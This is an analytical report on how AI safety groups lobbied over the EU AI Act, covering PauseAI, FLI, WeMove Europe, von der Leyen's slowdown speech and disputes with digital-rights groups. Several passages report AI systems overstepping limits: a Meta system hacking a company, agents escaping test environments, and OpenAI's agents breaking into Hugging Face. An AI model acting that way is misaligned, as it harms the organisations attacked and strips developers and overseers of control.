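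On 12 November Parliament went further, passing a non-binding resolution by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. It asked the EU to ensure strategic autonomy at every stage of AI production and to prioritise European AI tools, especially in its own institutions. It also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role, The Brussels Times reported.

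The rapporteur was Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP. The totals do not show how each group voted, but the EPP must have supplied many of the votes in favour. Without EPP votes, at least 93 would have had to come from the groups to its right and the non-attached members, based on the seats of July 2024.

Kefalogiannis's draft report (2026), dated 25 March, already compared AI with nuclear technology and called for a global treaty, but it did not mention non-proliferation or strategic autonomy. The version the Constitutional Affairs Committee adopted in October contained both a priority for European technology and the non-proliferation model, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej. These ideas therefore entered during the committee stage, when outsiders have the best chance of getting their wording into a text.

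There is no good evidence that an AI safety group put them there. The draft has no annex listing outside contributors. The dangers it mentions include disinformation and manipulation in elections, lost jobs and false statements by chatbots, but not loss of control or weapons, which an AI safety group would almost certainly have included. Much of the text concerns Parliament's own powers, including a new observatory to help its committees follow AI.

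Kefalogiannis also had other sources for the treaty. On 14 April, members of national parliaments met the committee to discuss a possible international convention on AI. The draft programme, the European Parliament's *The institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence in the context of European integration* (2026), provisionally listed the UN's technology envoy and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as speakers but left the panellists' names blank. Comparisons with nuclear weapons had also become common enough that Voss used one in October when he proposed international inspections.

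The two requests are in tension. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. Other members promise not to acquire such weapons and accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A similar treaty on AI might let the United States and China keep the most capable models while everyone else agreed not to build them. Europe would then have to give up part of its autonomy or hurry to join the leaders before the treaty barred newcomers. France took the second course with nuclear weapons, building its own and joining the treaty only in 1992.

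MEPs could avoid this choice because the resolution binds nobody. It calls for both the treaty that supporters of regulation wanted and the preference for European products that supporters of European industry wanted. According to caleaeuropeana.ro, it also calls for safeguards during development that do not unduly hinder innovation or competitiveness. Even an MEP who had voted to relax the AI Act could therefore support it.

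### Leverage or another competitor

Whether building AI would make Europe safer depends on what it builds. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

| What Europe builds | What it could gain | Risk of speeding up a race |
|---|---|---|
| Government teams that test models | Better evidence and a stronger case for early access | Low |
| Specialised models | Fewer services that depend on American models | Fairly low |
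| Large data centres | Something foreign developers would not want to lose | High, if they use the extra power to train models |
| A leading general-purpose model | An alternative if the EU has to ban a foreign one | High |

The case for leverage is strongest when the EU has to punish a company. If half of Europe's hospitals relied on one American model, the Commission could hardly order its withdrawal, however dangerous it proved. With a decent European substitute, the Commission could credibly threaten to do so. The anonymous EU official who told AFP that dependence might temper enforcement made much the same point. This is a good reason to want an alternative, even one slightly worse than the best American model.

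It is much less clear how Europe would use capacity to slow AI down elsewhere. Caroline's data centres would mainly serve European customers, so cutting off access would hurt Europeans first. Threatening to do so would put pressure on an American developer only if it also needed the data centres to train models or serve people in other countries. Washington could also restrict chip exports before Europe had built enough capacity to bargain with.

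Europe had to wait months for Mythos even though it already controls ASML, a company that the whole AI industry needs. Negele and colleagues judged that Europe's main sources of leverage gave it only limited influence. Using ASML as a threat would invite retaliation, and the governments concerned would have to agree to take that risk together. The need for agreement is the best argument for Caroline's coalition, because a small group of countries with similar interests might agree faster than all 27 EU members.

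A European laboratory that stayed a year behind the leading developers would do little to speed them up, but it could not slow them down either. If it caught up, it would gain influence but become another competitor with a reason to hurry. Petropoulos and colleagues could fairly reply that a public institution would have no shareholders to satisfy and could publish safety methods for everyone to use. Those advantages are real, but they apply mostly to the research side of the plan and less to building leading systems.

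Building AI also gives governments a reason to resist regulating it. France argued against binding rules in 2023 to protect Mistral, although the company was tiny. A government that had invested billions of euros in an AI laboratory, or had thousands of jobs in new data centres, would have far more to protect. By helping to create a European AI industry, AI safety groups may therefore create their strongest opponent.

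Europe has some influence through law even without its own AI capacity. In September 2026 von der Leyen proposed talks with the main AI developers about how to "pace" the technology, and argued that the AI Act positioned Europe to shape global efforts. AFP called this a tall order without American support. Building European models would not remove that obstacle, because the developers that most need to slow down would still be American and Chinese.

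Most of these doubts do not apply to testing. Skilled evaluators can tell a regulator what a model can do without building a rival to it. The British experience with Mythos suggests that developers value such skill, even if it cannot overcome a developer's refusal. A testing institute is also far cheaper than a frontier laboratory, so it is surprising that the most prominent proposals were for much larger projects. Politicians may find a new CERN more inspiring than more staff for the AI Office.

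### Whose sovereignty

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies concentrated power in technology, criticised European industrial policy on AI soon after Draghi's report appeared. It warned that without a clear idea of the public interest, Europe might spend incoherently, enrich the large technology companies that already dominate AI, or fund surveillance and other harmful uses.

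The warning about the giants arises because a few large American companies control much of the computing power and capital that a European start-up needs, and often its route to customers. Public money for the start-up can therefore end up with those companies. Aleph Alpha shifted from training its own models to helping customers use AI, and Mistral was also hinting that its main product would be a platform for developers.

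CFG's laboratory would partly avoid this problem, because a public institution would control its own results and could charge companies for licences. It would still have to buy chips, most of them designed in America. In "Europe 2031", Caroline instead accepts American ownership as long as the data centres stand on European soil under European law, and admits that this looked like "the opposite of sovereignty". American companies would pay for much of the construction, which answers the complaint about public money, but they would also get faster permits and lighter rules than most European businesses.

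AI Now also found that European AI firms were selling trust, compliance and "Europeanness" as advantages over American rivals. FLI had hoped for something like this when it argued that strict rules could build a European brand. But AI Now warned that firms that make money from compliance may press for interpretations of the law that suit their own products.

Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has asked whose interests AI sovereignty serves. The answer differs among Europeans. A rule requiring public bodies to buy European products helps a Paris start-up but may leave a hospital with a worse product. Taxpayers bear the risk that a €30 billion laboratory fails. Whether an AI system is European or American matters little to someone whose job application it unfairly rejects.

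Supporters of European capacity can reply that this applicant has rights only if somebody can enforce them, and that a regulator has more power over a company whose staff, computers and owners are in Europe. Court orders and fines are indeed easier to enforce against such a company. But somebody must still decide what a European laboratory should build and who should be able to stop it. Under CFG's plan, the governments that had paid for the laboratory would decide.

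## Speaking openly of catastrophe, and the dispute with digital-rights groups

PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of more capable models until developers can show they are safe, and it says openly that the alternative could be human extinction. It does not ask for lighter rules for European developers or a European laboratory to rival the American ones. ControlAI has made a similar argument to British parliamentarians. When FLI asked for duties on developers in 2022, it talked instead about unsafe products and unfair costs, so a lawmaker could agree without considering extinction.

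Concern for small firms' costs can justify making OpenAI document its models, but it can't justify stopping the company from training the next one, so a group that wants a pause has to give its actual reason. Doing so may also win firmer support, because a lawmaker who backs a rule to help small firms may drop it when those firms complain. Lawmakers who fear losing control of AI are harder to find, but they will probably want to keep the rule.

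### How MEPs answered the pause letter

In a March 2023 letter, FLI openly warned of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans, and asked for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Twelve MEPs working on the AI Act replied in April. They disagreed with some of FLI's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that AI needed significant political action, according to the Irish Independent's *MEPs say world leaders must agree principles for use of artificial intelligence*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI is moving too fast* reports that the MEPs wanted preliminary rules for powerful general-purpose AI and a world summit. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" in a tweet that Telecoms.com reproduced in *Europe gets a bit more concerned about AI*.

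So the letter got FLI a quick public answer from the people writing the law, who shared FLI's alarm but didn't adopt its remedy. The letter may have hurried them, but it can't have given them the idea of regulating such models, since the rapporteurs had already proposed in February to classify AI that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk.

### PauseAI in the European Parliament

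PauseAI held a conference inside Parliament on 23 February 2026, at the end of a three-day gathering of its volunteers in Brussels. It had first planned the gathering for December. The new date allowed Stuart Russell to join a panel with lawmakers, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

Outside groups need an MEP to host an event in Parliament. PauseAI did not name its host, but its *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes four MEPs.

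| MEP | Group | View expressed at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ondřej Kolář | EPP | something terrible might happen unless governments regulate the pace of development |
| Brando Benifei | S&D | loss of control is a real threat |
| Victor Negrescu | S&D | AI needs a global approach, and Europe can still influence it |
| Saskia Bricmont | Greens/EFA | momentum is gathering towards a moratorium |

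Russell told them that the world was heading for a loss of control. He said most experts put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. Those figures are high compared with the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. The median answer was 5%, although between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. The survey's questions were about advanced AI in general, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

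PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked the MEPs to support a pause in developing superintelligence. For the demonstration that followed, PauseAI spelled out what it wanted from the EU:

- negotiations on a global treaty to pause development beyond the current state of the art, until safety research has made demonstrable progress
- international oversight, with monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and enforceable limits
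- democratic decisions about the technology, so that a few companies and governments do not make them alone

Fournes also had to explain why Brussels should act when Washington had just rejected global governance of AI. He argued that other countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that EU data protection law had changed practices worldwide without American participation. Neither comparison is very good. The United States helped to negotiate the Paris agreement in 2015. Data protection law works because foreign companies want European customers, but a company can train a model in Texas without selling anything in Europe.

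Fournes also argued that Europe already had leverage through ASML and Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines. So even a group that speaks openly of extinction appealed to European power, though it wanted to use that power to stop a race that others wanted Europe to join.

Much of the discussion was about more familiar worries. FLI's Risto Uuk talked about jobs and predicted that managerial skills would no longer be needed within four years. Benifei said that the International Monetary Fund expected AI to replace 60% of roles in advanced economies, but the Fund had estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs there, and that roughly half of those might benefit.

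### What Kolář's support was worth

Kolář was the most interesting person in the room for anyone counting votes, because he belongs to TOP 09, a Czech party in the EPP. He thanked Fournes for sharing "the worries I have" and accepted the argument about catastrophe without needing it framed around costs to small firms. By contrast, Kai Zenner, adviser to the EPP's Axel Voss, had written in 2023 that artificial general intelligence did not really fit in the AI Act.

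This is easy to overstate. Regulating the pace of development is a much weaker measure than pausing it. Kolář did not negotiate the AI Act or the Omnibus for the EPP, whose lead member on the Omnibus was Arba Kokalari. The only detailed account of the meeting comes from its organiser, which had good reason to quote the friendliest remarks, and MEPs who find the subject ridiculous presumably stayed away.

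About 100 people demonstrated outside Parliament afterwards. A month later MEPs voted overwhelmingly to delay and relax parts of the AI Act. The vote shows that Russell's warning had not made them more cautious about the Act in general, but not that they had rejected it, because the changes mostly concerned other kinds of AI. In November Parliament asked for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, the closest it has come to PauseAI's proposed treaty. There is no sign that PauseAI influenced this request.

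### A petition against "rogue AI"

In August 2026 a much larger organisation, WeMove Europe, started a petition for a pause after Meta disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked a real company. WeMove Europe runs online campaigns on many subjects and says it has more than 700,000 people in its community.

WeMove Europe's petition has two versions. The trial version, *Stop rogue AI tech!* (2026), asked the EU to "legislate a pause" in developing the most dangerous systems until their builders could prove to independent evaluators that they were safe. The main version, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), makes a softer central request, that the EU "lead efforts towards" a temporary pause, and adds six specific demands. Some could have come from PauseAI, such as proof of safety before a company builds or releases its most powerful systems, and a global committee to oversee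 a pause until there is a treaty. Others are closer to what consumer and digital-rights groups want, including legal responsibility for harm, openness about how companies build and test their systems, and human control over important decisions.

WeMove also became less precise about the danger. It first wrote that three major companies had reported AI systems breaching real organisations, and later that AI had "gone rogue" three times. Unfortunately, it dropped the first wording, which was more exact and alarming enough.

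WeMove may have changed the wording because supporters responded better to it, or because its staff thought a global pause was more realistic than a European one. Either way, it presented the danger as something billionaires were doing to ordinary people. None of the six demands mentions European companies or dependence on America. The autonomy argument was designed for lawmakers, and WeMove evidently saw little use for it in collecting signatures.

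### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He said that people building AI strongly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Officials in Brussels stayed calm and pointed to the AI Act, according to a Politico report retold by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs Parliament's working group on the law, said the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario. Benifei, the other co-chair, said Europe now had to enforce the law in full. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had a legal framework for the risks of advanced models. Some officials saw a chance to show critics of EU regulation that they had understood the danger first.

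They had a point, since the Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks and the Code of Practice includes loss of control among them. The AI Office had also hired outside specialists such as METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models. But requiring developers to assess a risk does not guarantee that anyone can control it, and the office had few people to check the assessments.

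Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen took up the call in her annual speech to Parliament on 16 September. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time "to pace the frontier", and that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts.

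Von der Leyen built her case on hacking. She warned that new models would soon allow it on an unprecedented scale, and treated AI agents' escapes from their test environments as an early sign of worse to come, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). EPP members could accept this argument more easily than one about extinction, because hacking is a severe danger that politicians already know how to talk about, with victims they can name. In May the Croatian EPP member Sunčana Glavak had already told Parliament, in a debate about Anthropic's Mythos model, that Europe had to become more sovereign to respond to such security risks, as tportal's *Europarlamentarci upozorili* reports.

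Von der Leyen offered little in practice. She promised a meeting, with no date, and joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and early warning. She offered to support voluntary restraint by the companies, whereas PauseAI wanted a treaty that would bind them. Europe also loses little by supporting a slowdown when most of the companies that would have to slow down are elsewhere. Sceptical MEPs also pointed out that most of the companies are elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), but they did so to argue that Europe could not do much.

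Later that month Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that American opposition would not stop the EU from seeking international safety rules. The EU had just backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 more countries, for an international body to oversee AI safety, according to the Armenian news site Mitk.am.

EU leaders invited two outsiders to their first strategic discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November. Arthur Mensch of Mistral joined the part about competitiveness. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned for years that AI could escape human control, joined the part about safety and society, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*. After the meeting, von der Leyen spoke of the €500 billion or more that technological sovereignty would require. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that leaders will return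 to AI on 5 February 2027, but it reports no new safety measure.

### What the advocates contributed

Von der Leyen explained the speech by saying, "After the HuggingFace incident, developers are ringing the alarm" (Eunews, *AI and climate*, 2026), and then turned to the chief executives. She did not credit any campaign. Cori Crider, head of the Future of Tech Institute, complained in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

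The timing supports her account. PauseAI and others had been asking for a slowdown for more than three years, and the Commission's president endorsed one about a week after Amodei did. Incidents and developers surely explain most of the timing of the president's statement, and Amodei supplied the phrase.

Advocates had done some of the earlier work. In her September 2023 speech, von der Leyen repeated a one-sentence statement that governments should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Amodei and Altman had signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, an American safety group, had published it and collected the signatures. The calm reply that "we already have a law" was also possible only because the law covered advanced models, as FLI had wanted since 2021.

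The developers' warning carried more weight with von der Leyen, but the developers also proposed their own remedy. Uuk welcomed the speech as unusually direct but said it lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Soares and Jahangir also quote Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, who found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after her Commission had worked with industry to remove some of them. Critics from digital-rights groups had long suspected that talk of catastrophe would lead politicians to look to the companies for guidance in this way.

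### Two kinds of non-profit

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, a paper presented in July 2026, the University of Amsterdam political scientist Lisa Fenner compares how two very active organisations argued their positions on the AI Act. One is a traditional digital-rights group, and the other is a newer, US-based group that works only on AI. Fenner reconstructs each group's framing, meaning which risks and harms it presented as most important and what regulation it thought these called for. The digital-rights group put fundamental rights first, while the other mainly wanted protection from existential and systemic risks.

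Fenner expects the two views to compete. Civil society has so little room to influence EU policy that one idea of risk is likely to win out.

In an earlier version of the paper, based on a systematic analysis of policy and campaign documents, Fenner attributes the split to institutional, organisational and financial factors, which usefully corrects the idea that the two sides simply hold different philosophies. A group with lawyers who have spent years on privacy cases will look for breaches of rights, while one with technical staff and money from donors close to effective altruism will look for dangerous capabilities.

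Documents can show what a group argued, but not which lawmakers were persuaded. Fenner picked the two organisations as examples of the divide, so these two cases cannot be used to estimate how many groups fall in between, as ALLAI and Pour Demain seem to.

### AlgorithmWatch's criticism

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, has made the fullest case against the catastrophic framing. It accepts that AI may pose long-term risks, but in the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to how some people rank those risks above everything else.

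Their main target is longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. To use invented figures, suppose that 10 trillion people might live in the future and that a policy reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 10 million lives. By this calculation, the policy is worth more than almost any rule that protects job applicants from discrimination, even if nobody has good evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. Müller and Spielkamp call this false precision, since the probabilities come from asking experts about something that has never happened. They add that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights because they are hard to count.

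Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the two sides cannot really have a dialogue, because a longtermist may agree that discrimination matters but will always find that extinction matters more. They think causation could also run the other way, with rights violations weakening democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. They admit that more research is needed to show how much longtermists neglect such risks.

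They also object to the money and interests involved, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research and arguing that distant risks suit companies because preventing them does not threaten anyone's present business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, goes further and contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by casting doubt on the harm they were doing. The article argues that AI companies instead exaggerate a future harm to distract from the present one, and portray themselves as the only people who can prevent it.

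Some of Kayser-Bril's history is questionable. He treats the 2023 pause letter as a move by executives, but FLI organised it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. He also writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after her extinction speech. If he means the Omnibus, it came more than two years after the speech.

Google fought the stricter tier for the most capable models in 2023, and developers resisted outside evaluation. Companies should have welcomed such rules if fear of catastrophe were mainly a tool of industry. But Microsoft argued in autumn 2023 for rules covering only the most capable models, and in 2025 Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk in the Code of Practice. Companies can use the fear to get rid of other duties even if they didn't invent it.

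### The safety groups' answer

AI safety groups mostly reply that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. Mark Brakel of FLI said in 2022 that the failures were already happening and might get worse. Five days after the conference in Brussels, PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Fournes told the crowd that people worried about safety, ethics, labour, democracy and art had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". The march drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, so the alliance was small, though the turnout was much larger than at PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

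A better reply to the philosophical objection is that fear of catastrophic AI does not depend on trillions of unborn people. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone alive in the next few decades, the expected loss would be about 80 million people who already exist, and their rights would be worth protecting under any moral theory. A critic can dispute the 1%, and Müller and Spielkamp say that such numbers are guesses, but uncertainty about a number is a weak reason to treat it as zero.

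The incidents of 2026 also made present and future harm harder to separate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a real company and escaped their developer's control. A digital-rights group could investigate the case as a failure of accountability, and PauseAI could cite it as a warning, though it does not prove that a later system will kill anyone.

None of this, including the speeches about unity, answers the complaint about resources. If a donor gives €1 million to study loss of control, that money does not go to a group that helps people wrongly accused by an algorithm.

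### The brief of 2023

At the most important point in the AI Act's development, safety groups and digital-rights groups both wanted it to cover general-purpose AI, despite their dispute. In 2023 the AI Now Institute published a policy brief arguing that the law must not exempt such systems. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, who had made a similar case in 2022, helped write it, as did Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had publicly attacked FLI's pause letter for distracting from real harms. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief.

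They argued that the harms in a general-purpose model begin with its developer's choices, such as which data to train it on, and that companies further down the chain cannot repair those harms. They therefore wanted the law to cover development as well as use. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

FLI had asked for almost the same thing a year earlier. The agreement probably mattered more to lawmakers than another letter from either side, because it came from people who clearly had not coordinated their views on extinction.

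They differed over testing. AI safety groups put great hope in outside evaluators who search a model for dangerous capabilities. The brief warned against writing narrow evaluation methods into law, because researchers still disagreed about them and a company might treat the test as a formality. It called for wide consultation, including with people outside industry. That worry is sensible and applies to the Code of Practice, under which a test for help with biological weapons will not show whether a model discriminates.

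### When they compete

AI safety and digital-rights groups help each other when the question is whether developers should have duties at all. A broad duty can serve both, and each additional supporter makes it harder to dismiss as a fringe demand. The groups are more likely to compete once someone has to list what the duty covers.

The Code of Practice is the clearest case, since its drafters kept testing for loss of control mandatory but dropped the requirement to test for discrimination. This seems to be the outcome Fenner expected, but there is no evidence that AI safety groups joined Google and Microsoft in asking for the change. Rights groups lost mainly to industry, although the drafters who worried most about catastrophe may have found this an easy concession.

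Parliament's resolution of November 2026 was non-binding, so it could include everybody's priorities with little conflict. Besides the international agreement, MEPs asked for new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, covering people's identity and likeness and the transparency of algorithms, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

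The AI Office has too few technical experts to investigate the concerns of both AI safety and digital-rights groups. If it assigns some to agents that hack, it has fewer to examine how a chatbot treats different users. Both kinds of group have good reason to ask for a bigger office before they argue about what it should investigate first.

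## What shows that the lobbying changed the law

AI safety groups asked for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, and it does. But digital-rights groups, an association of small firms and the French Presidency of the Council asked for the same thing, so the rule's adoption is weak evidence that any one of them brought it about.

Political scientists have had trouble for decades showing whether lobbying changed a law. In *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, Vannoni (2026) compares interest-group influence to the Higgs boson, which physicists spent nearly 50 years trying to detect. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) distinguishes three ways of studying influence and finds shortcomings in all of them.

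| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking participants | contacts and motives that no document records | whether people remember correctly or exaggerate |
| Tracing a proposal through its drafts | when a rule first appeared, and so which explanations come too late | what somebody told a drafter on the phone |
| Comparing requests with the law (preference attainment) | who got what they wanted | whether they caused it |

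### Asking the people involved

Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to please donors, and lawmakers may understate it to take the credit themselves. Kai Zenner's praise of FLI is fairly believable because he had little to gain from it. But he praised the staff's expertise and did not name a clause they had changed.

Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) contacted 17 civil-society organisations and interviewed six of them for *Beyond Code*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The six had followed the AI Act, a parallel AI treaty from the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), or both. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each.

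According to the interviews, some groups exchanged WhatsApp messages with parliamentary assistants, but this informal contact took years to build and was harder for anyone based far from Brussels. Parliament's two lead committees also approached organisations for advice.

The interviewees were much less sure about results. One said the impact of advocacy was hard to measure. Another said consultations could feel like a box-ticking exercise, although many decision-makers were willing to listen once a group reached them. The same interviewee's coalition had wanted a ban on mass surveillance. Parliament voted for it, but the ban was no longer in the text after the December 2023 trilogue.

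Six interviews are too few to measure civil society's influence. All six were with campaigners, who may blame a lack of access when their arguments failed to persuade. The interviewees are anonymous, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for an AI safety group.

### Comparing FLI's requests with the law

According to Vannoni, researchers have largely settled on preference attainment as the way to study influence. Its main advantage is that anyone can check the result, since the requests and the law are usually both public.

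The table shows the results of applying it to six requests from FLI's papers of May 2022 and July 2023. These results are matters of judgement. The article numbers refer to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Request | Year | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI | 2022, 2023 | Article 53 gives duties to providers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for open source | adopted |
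| Assess foreseeable misuse | 2022 | Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's use, but only if it poses systemic risk | partly adopted |
| Register in the EU database | 2022 | Articles 49 and 71 cover systems in high-risk fields; under Article 52, providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and it publishes a list | partly adopted |
| Third-party conformity assessment before sale | 2022, 2023 | Article 43 does not require it for models; under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model later | refused |
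| Know-your-customer checks | 2023 | no such duty in Articles 53 to 55 | refused |
| An independent AI Office | 2023 | Article 64 provides for an office, but inside the Commission | partly adopted |

If an adopted request counts as one point and a partly adopted one as half, FLI scored 2.5 out of 6, or 42%. The 2026 Omnibus does not change any of these results.

The score depends heavily on which requests go into the table and how strictly they are judged. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) also had chapters on whistleblowers and a right of complaint. The Commission's proposal provided for neither, but the final Act protects whistleblowers and lets people complain to a national authority. Counting both as adopted would raise FLI's score to 4.5 out of 8, or 56%. But FLI wanted much heavier duties for all developers than most of them received,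 so a stricter judge could mark the first request as only partly adopted, which would lower the original score to 33%.

The score also ignores the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of success depend on whether they account for what would apply without a new law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 means no duties for developers and 10 means everything FLI wanted. The starting point is 0, a company wants 2, and the law ends up at 5. The company looks more successful because it is 3 points from its goal, while FLI is 5 points away. But the law has moved 5 points towards FLI's goal, and the company is 1 point further from its own goal than before.

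FLI's result is less surprising, even given its small staff, in light of earlier research. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) argues that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking. Business can protect its interests when interest groups are not in serious conflict or when Parliament has a limited role. Neither condition held for general-purpose AI in 2023, so a non-profit could expect to win something.

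### What the wins and losses have in common

The AI Office is the weakest evidence of FLI's influence. Parliament proposed the office in its June 2023 position, a month before Brakel and Uuk wrote that FLI supported the proposal. A group can improve its score by asking for what lawmakers already intend to do.

The AI Office also has a simpler explanation. Once lawmakers had agreed to regulate a few very large developers, it would have made little sense for 27 national authorities to supervise them separately. According to a Council of the EU note, the Council Presidency told governments in late 2023 that the new rules for general-purpose models would require more centralised oversight, which the AI Office was to provide.

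Registration is almost the opposite case. FLI asked for it in May 2022, and the French text published that month applied the duty to register, among others, to general-purpose AI. Parliament's 2023 position also required developers to register foundation models. Yet the trilogue replaced this with a list of models that pose systemic risk. So a request can have support in both institutions and still lose much of its content in the final talks.

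Of FLI's requests, know-your-customer checks were the one other non-profits shared least. Brakel and Uuk drafted a complete clause for Parliament's text and a recital to explain it. They noted that Microsoft had proposed a version of these checks for sensitive uses and that OpenAI also favoured them, so opposition from the largest developers does not obviously explain why lawmakers refused the request. Lawmakers may have disliked the idea of American companies monitoring European customers, or they may have had too much else to settle.

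FLI did best on coverage, where it had the most allies, and failed on the request that hardly any other non-profit made. This is what one would expect if FLI's influence depended on others wanting the same thing, but also if FLI had no influence and happened to agree with the people who did.

### Did the Council get there first?

Dates can help to separate these possibilities. The Council's first article on general-purpose AI came six months before FLI's draft articles, but it was an exemption, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* confirm. The Council therefore put the subject on the agenda but cannot have given FLI the idea of imposing duties.

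The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had raised the issue earlier still, in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, nearly four months before the exemption. The paper discussed biased output from GPT-3, according to literature notes titled *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*. If it had any effect on the Slovenian Presidency, the effect was the opposite of what FLI wanted. Slovenia also had plenty of other advice. The Council of the EU reported that 18 governments had sent written contributions before Slovenia drafted its text.

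France reversed the exemption on 13 May 2022. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) dates FLI's draft articles to 1 May, although the first of the month may be a placeholder. Twelve days would have been very little time for France to read the draft articles, change its position and prepare a legal text. FLI wrote that France was already reviewing comments from other governments. FLI's March 2022 paper came early enough to have had some effect, but so did ALLAI's paper and Axel Voss's draft opinion.

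France gave its reasons in a covering note to the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). It wanted a better balance of duties between developers of general-purpose AI and the companies that might build high-risk products on it. FLI, ALLAI and the small firms' association were all making this argument about downstream companies, so the shared argument had reached the people drafting the text. The note does not mention European dependence on American developers, the appeal to autonomy that may have been FLI's own addition.

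### Did ChatGPT do the work?

The dated texts only partly support the connection between the rapid spread of generative AI and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Nathalie Smuha's commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, makes this connection and points out that the first draft had no such rules. Many accounts of the Act begin with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

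| Part of the final rules | Official text that already contained it | Before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| A description of general-purpose AI | Slovenian text, November 2021 | yes |
| Duties for its developers | French text, May 2022 | yes |
| A duty to give downstream companies information | French text, May 2022 | yes |
| Duties that apply whether or not high-risk use is possible | Parliament's position, June 2023 | no |
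| Stricter duties for the most capable models | trilogue texts, autumn 2023 | no |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can hardly have shaped it. The position kept duties for developers but left the details to a later Commission act, a delay that Brakel and Uuk objected to. It also kept the French exemption for developers that excluded high-risk uses.

Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, but with a clause that let developers easily escape their duties. Parliament's lead rapporteurs left the subject out of their April 2022 draft and took it up seriously only in February 2023, amid wide public discussion of chatbots. The final Act has no such clause for providers of models. FLI had asked for the clause to be removed, but ChatGPT better explains Parliament's sudden interest than FLI's position paper does.

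The earlier lobbying may still have helped. When chatbots became famous, lawmakers already had definitions, draft duties and an argument about downstream companies to work with. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *EU AI Act* page lists a civil-society letter on general-purpose AI from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Groups that had prepared their case beforehand could offer text when lawmakers suddenly needed it. This seems the most plausible way FLI affected the law, though it is hard to prove because other groups had prepared too.

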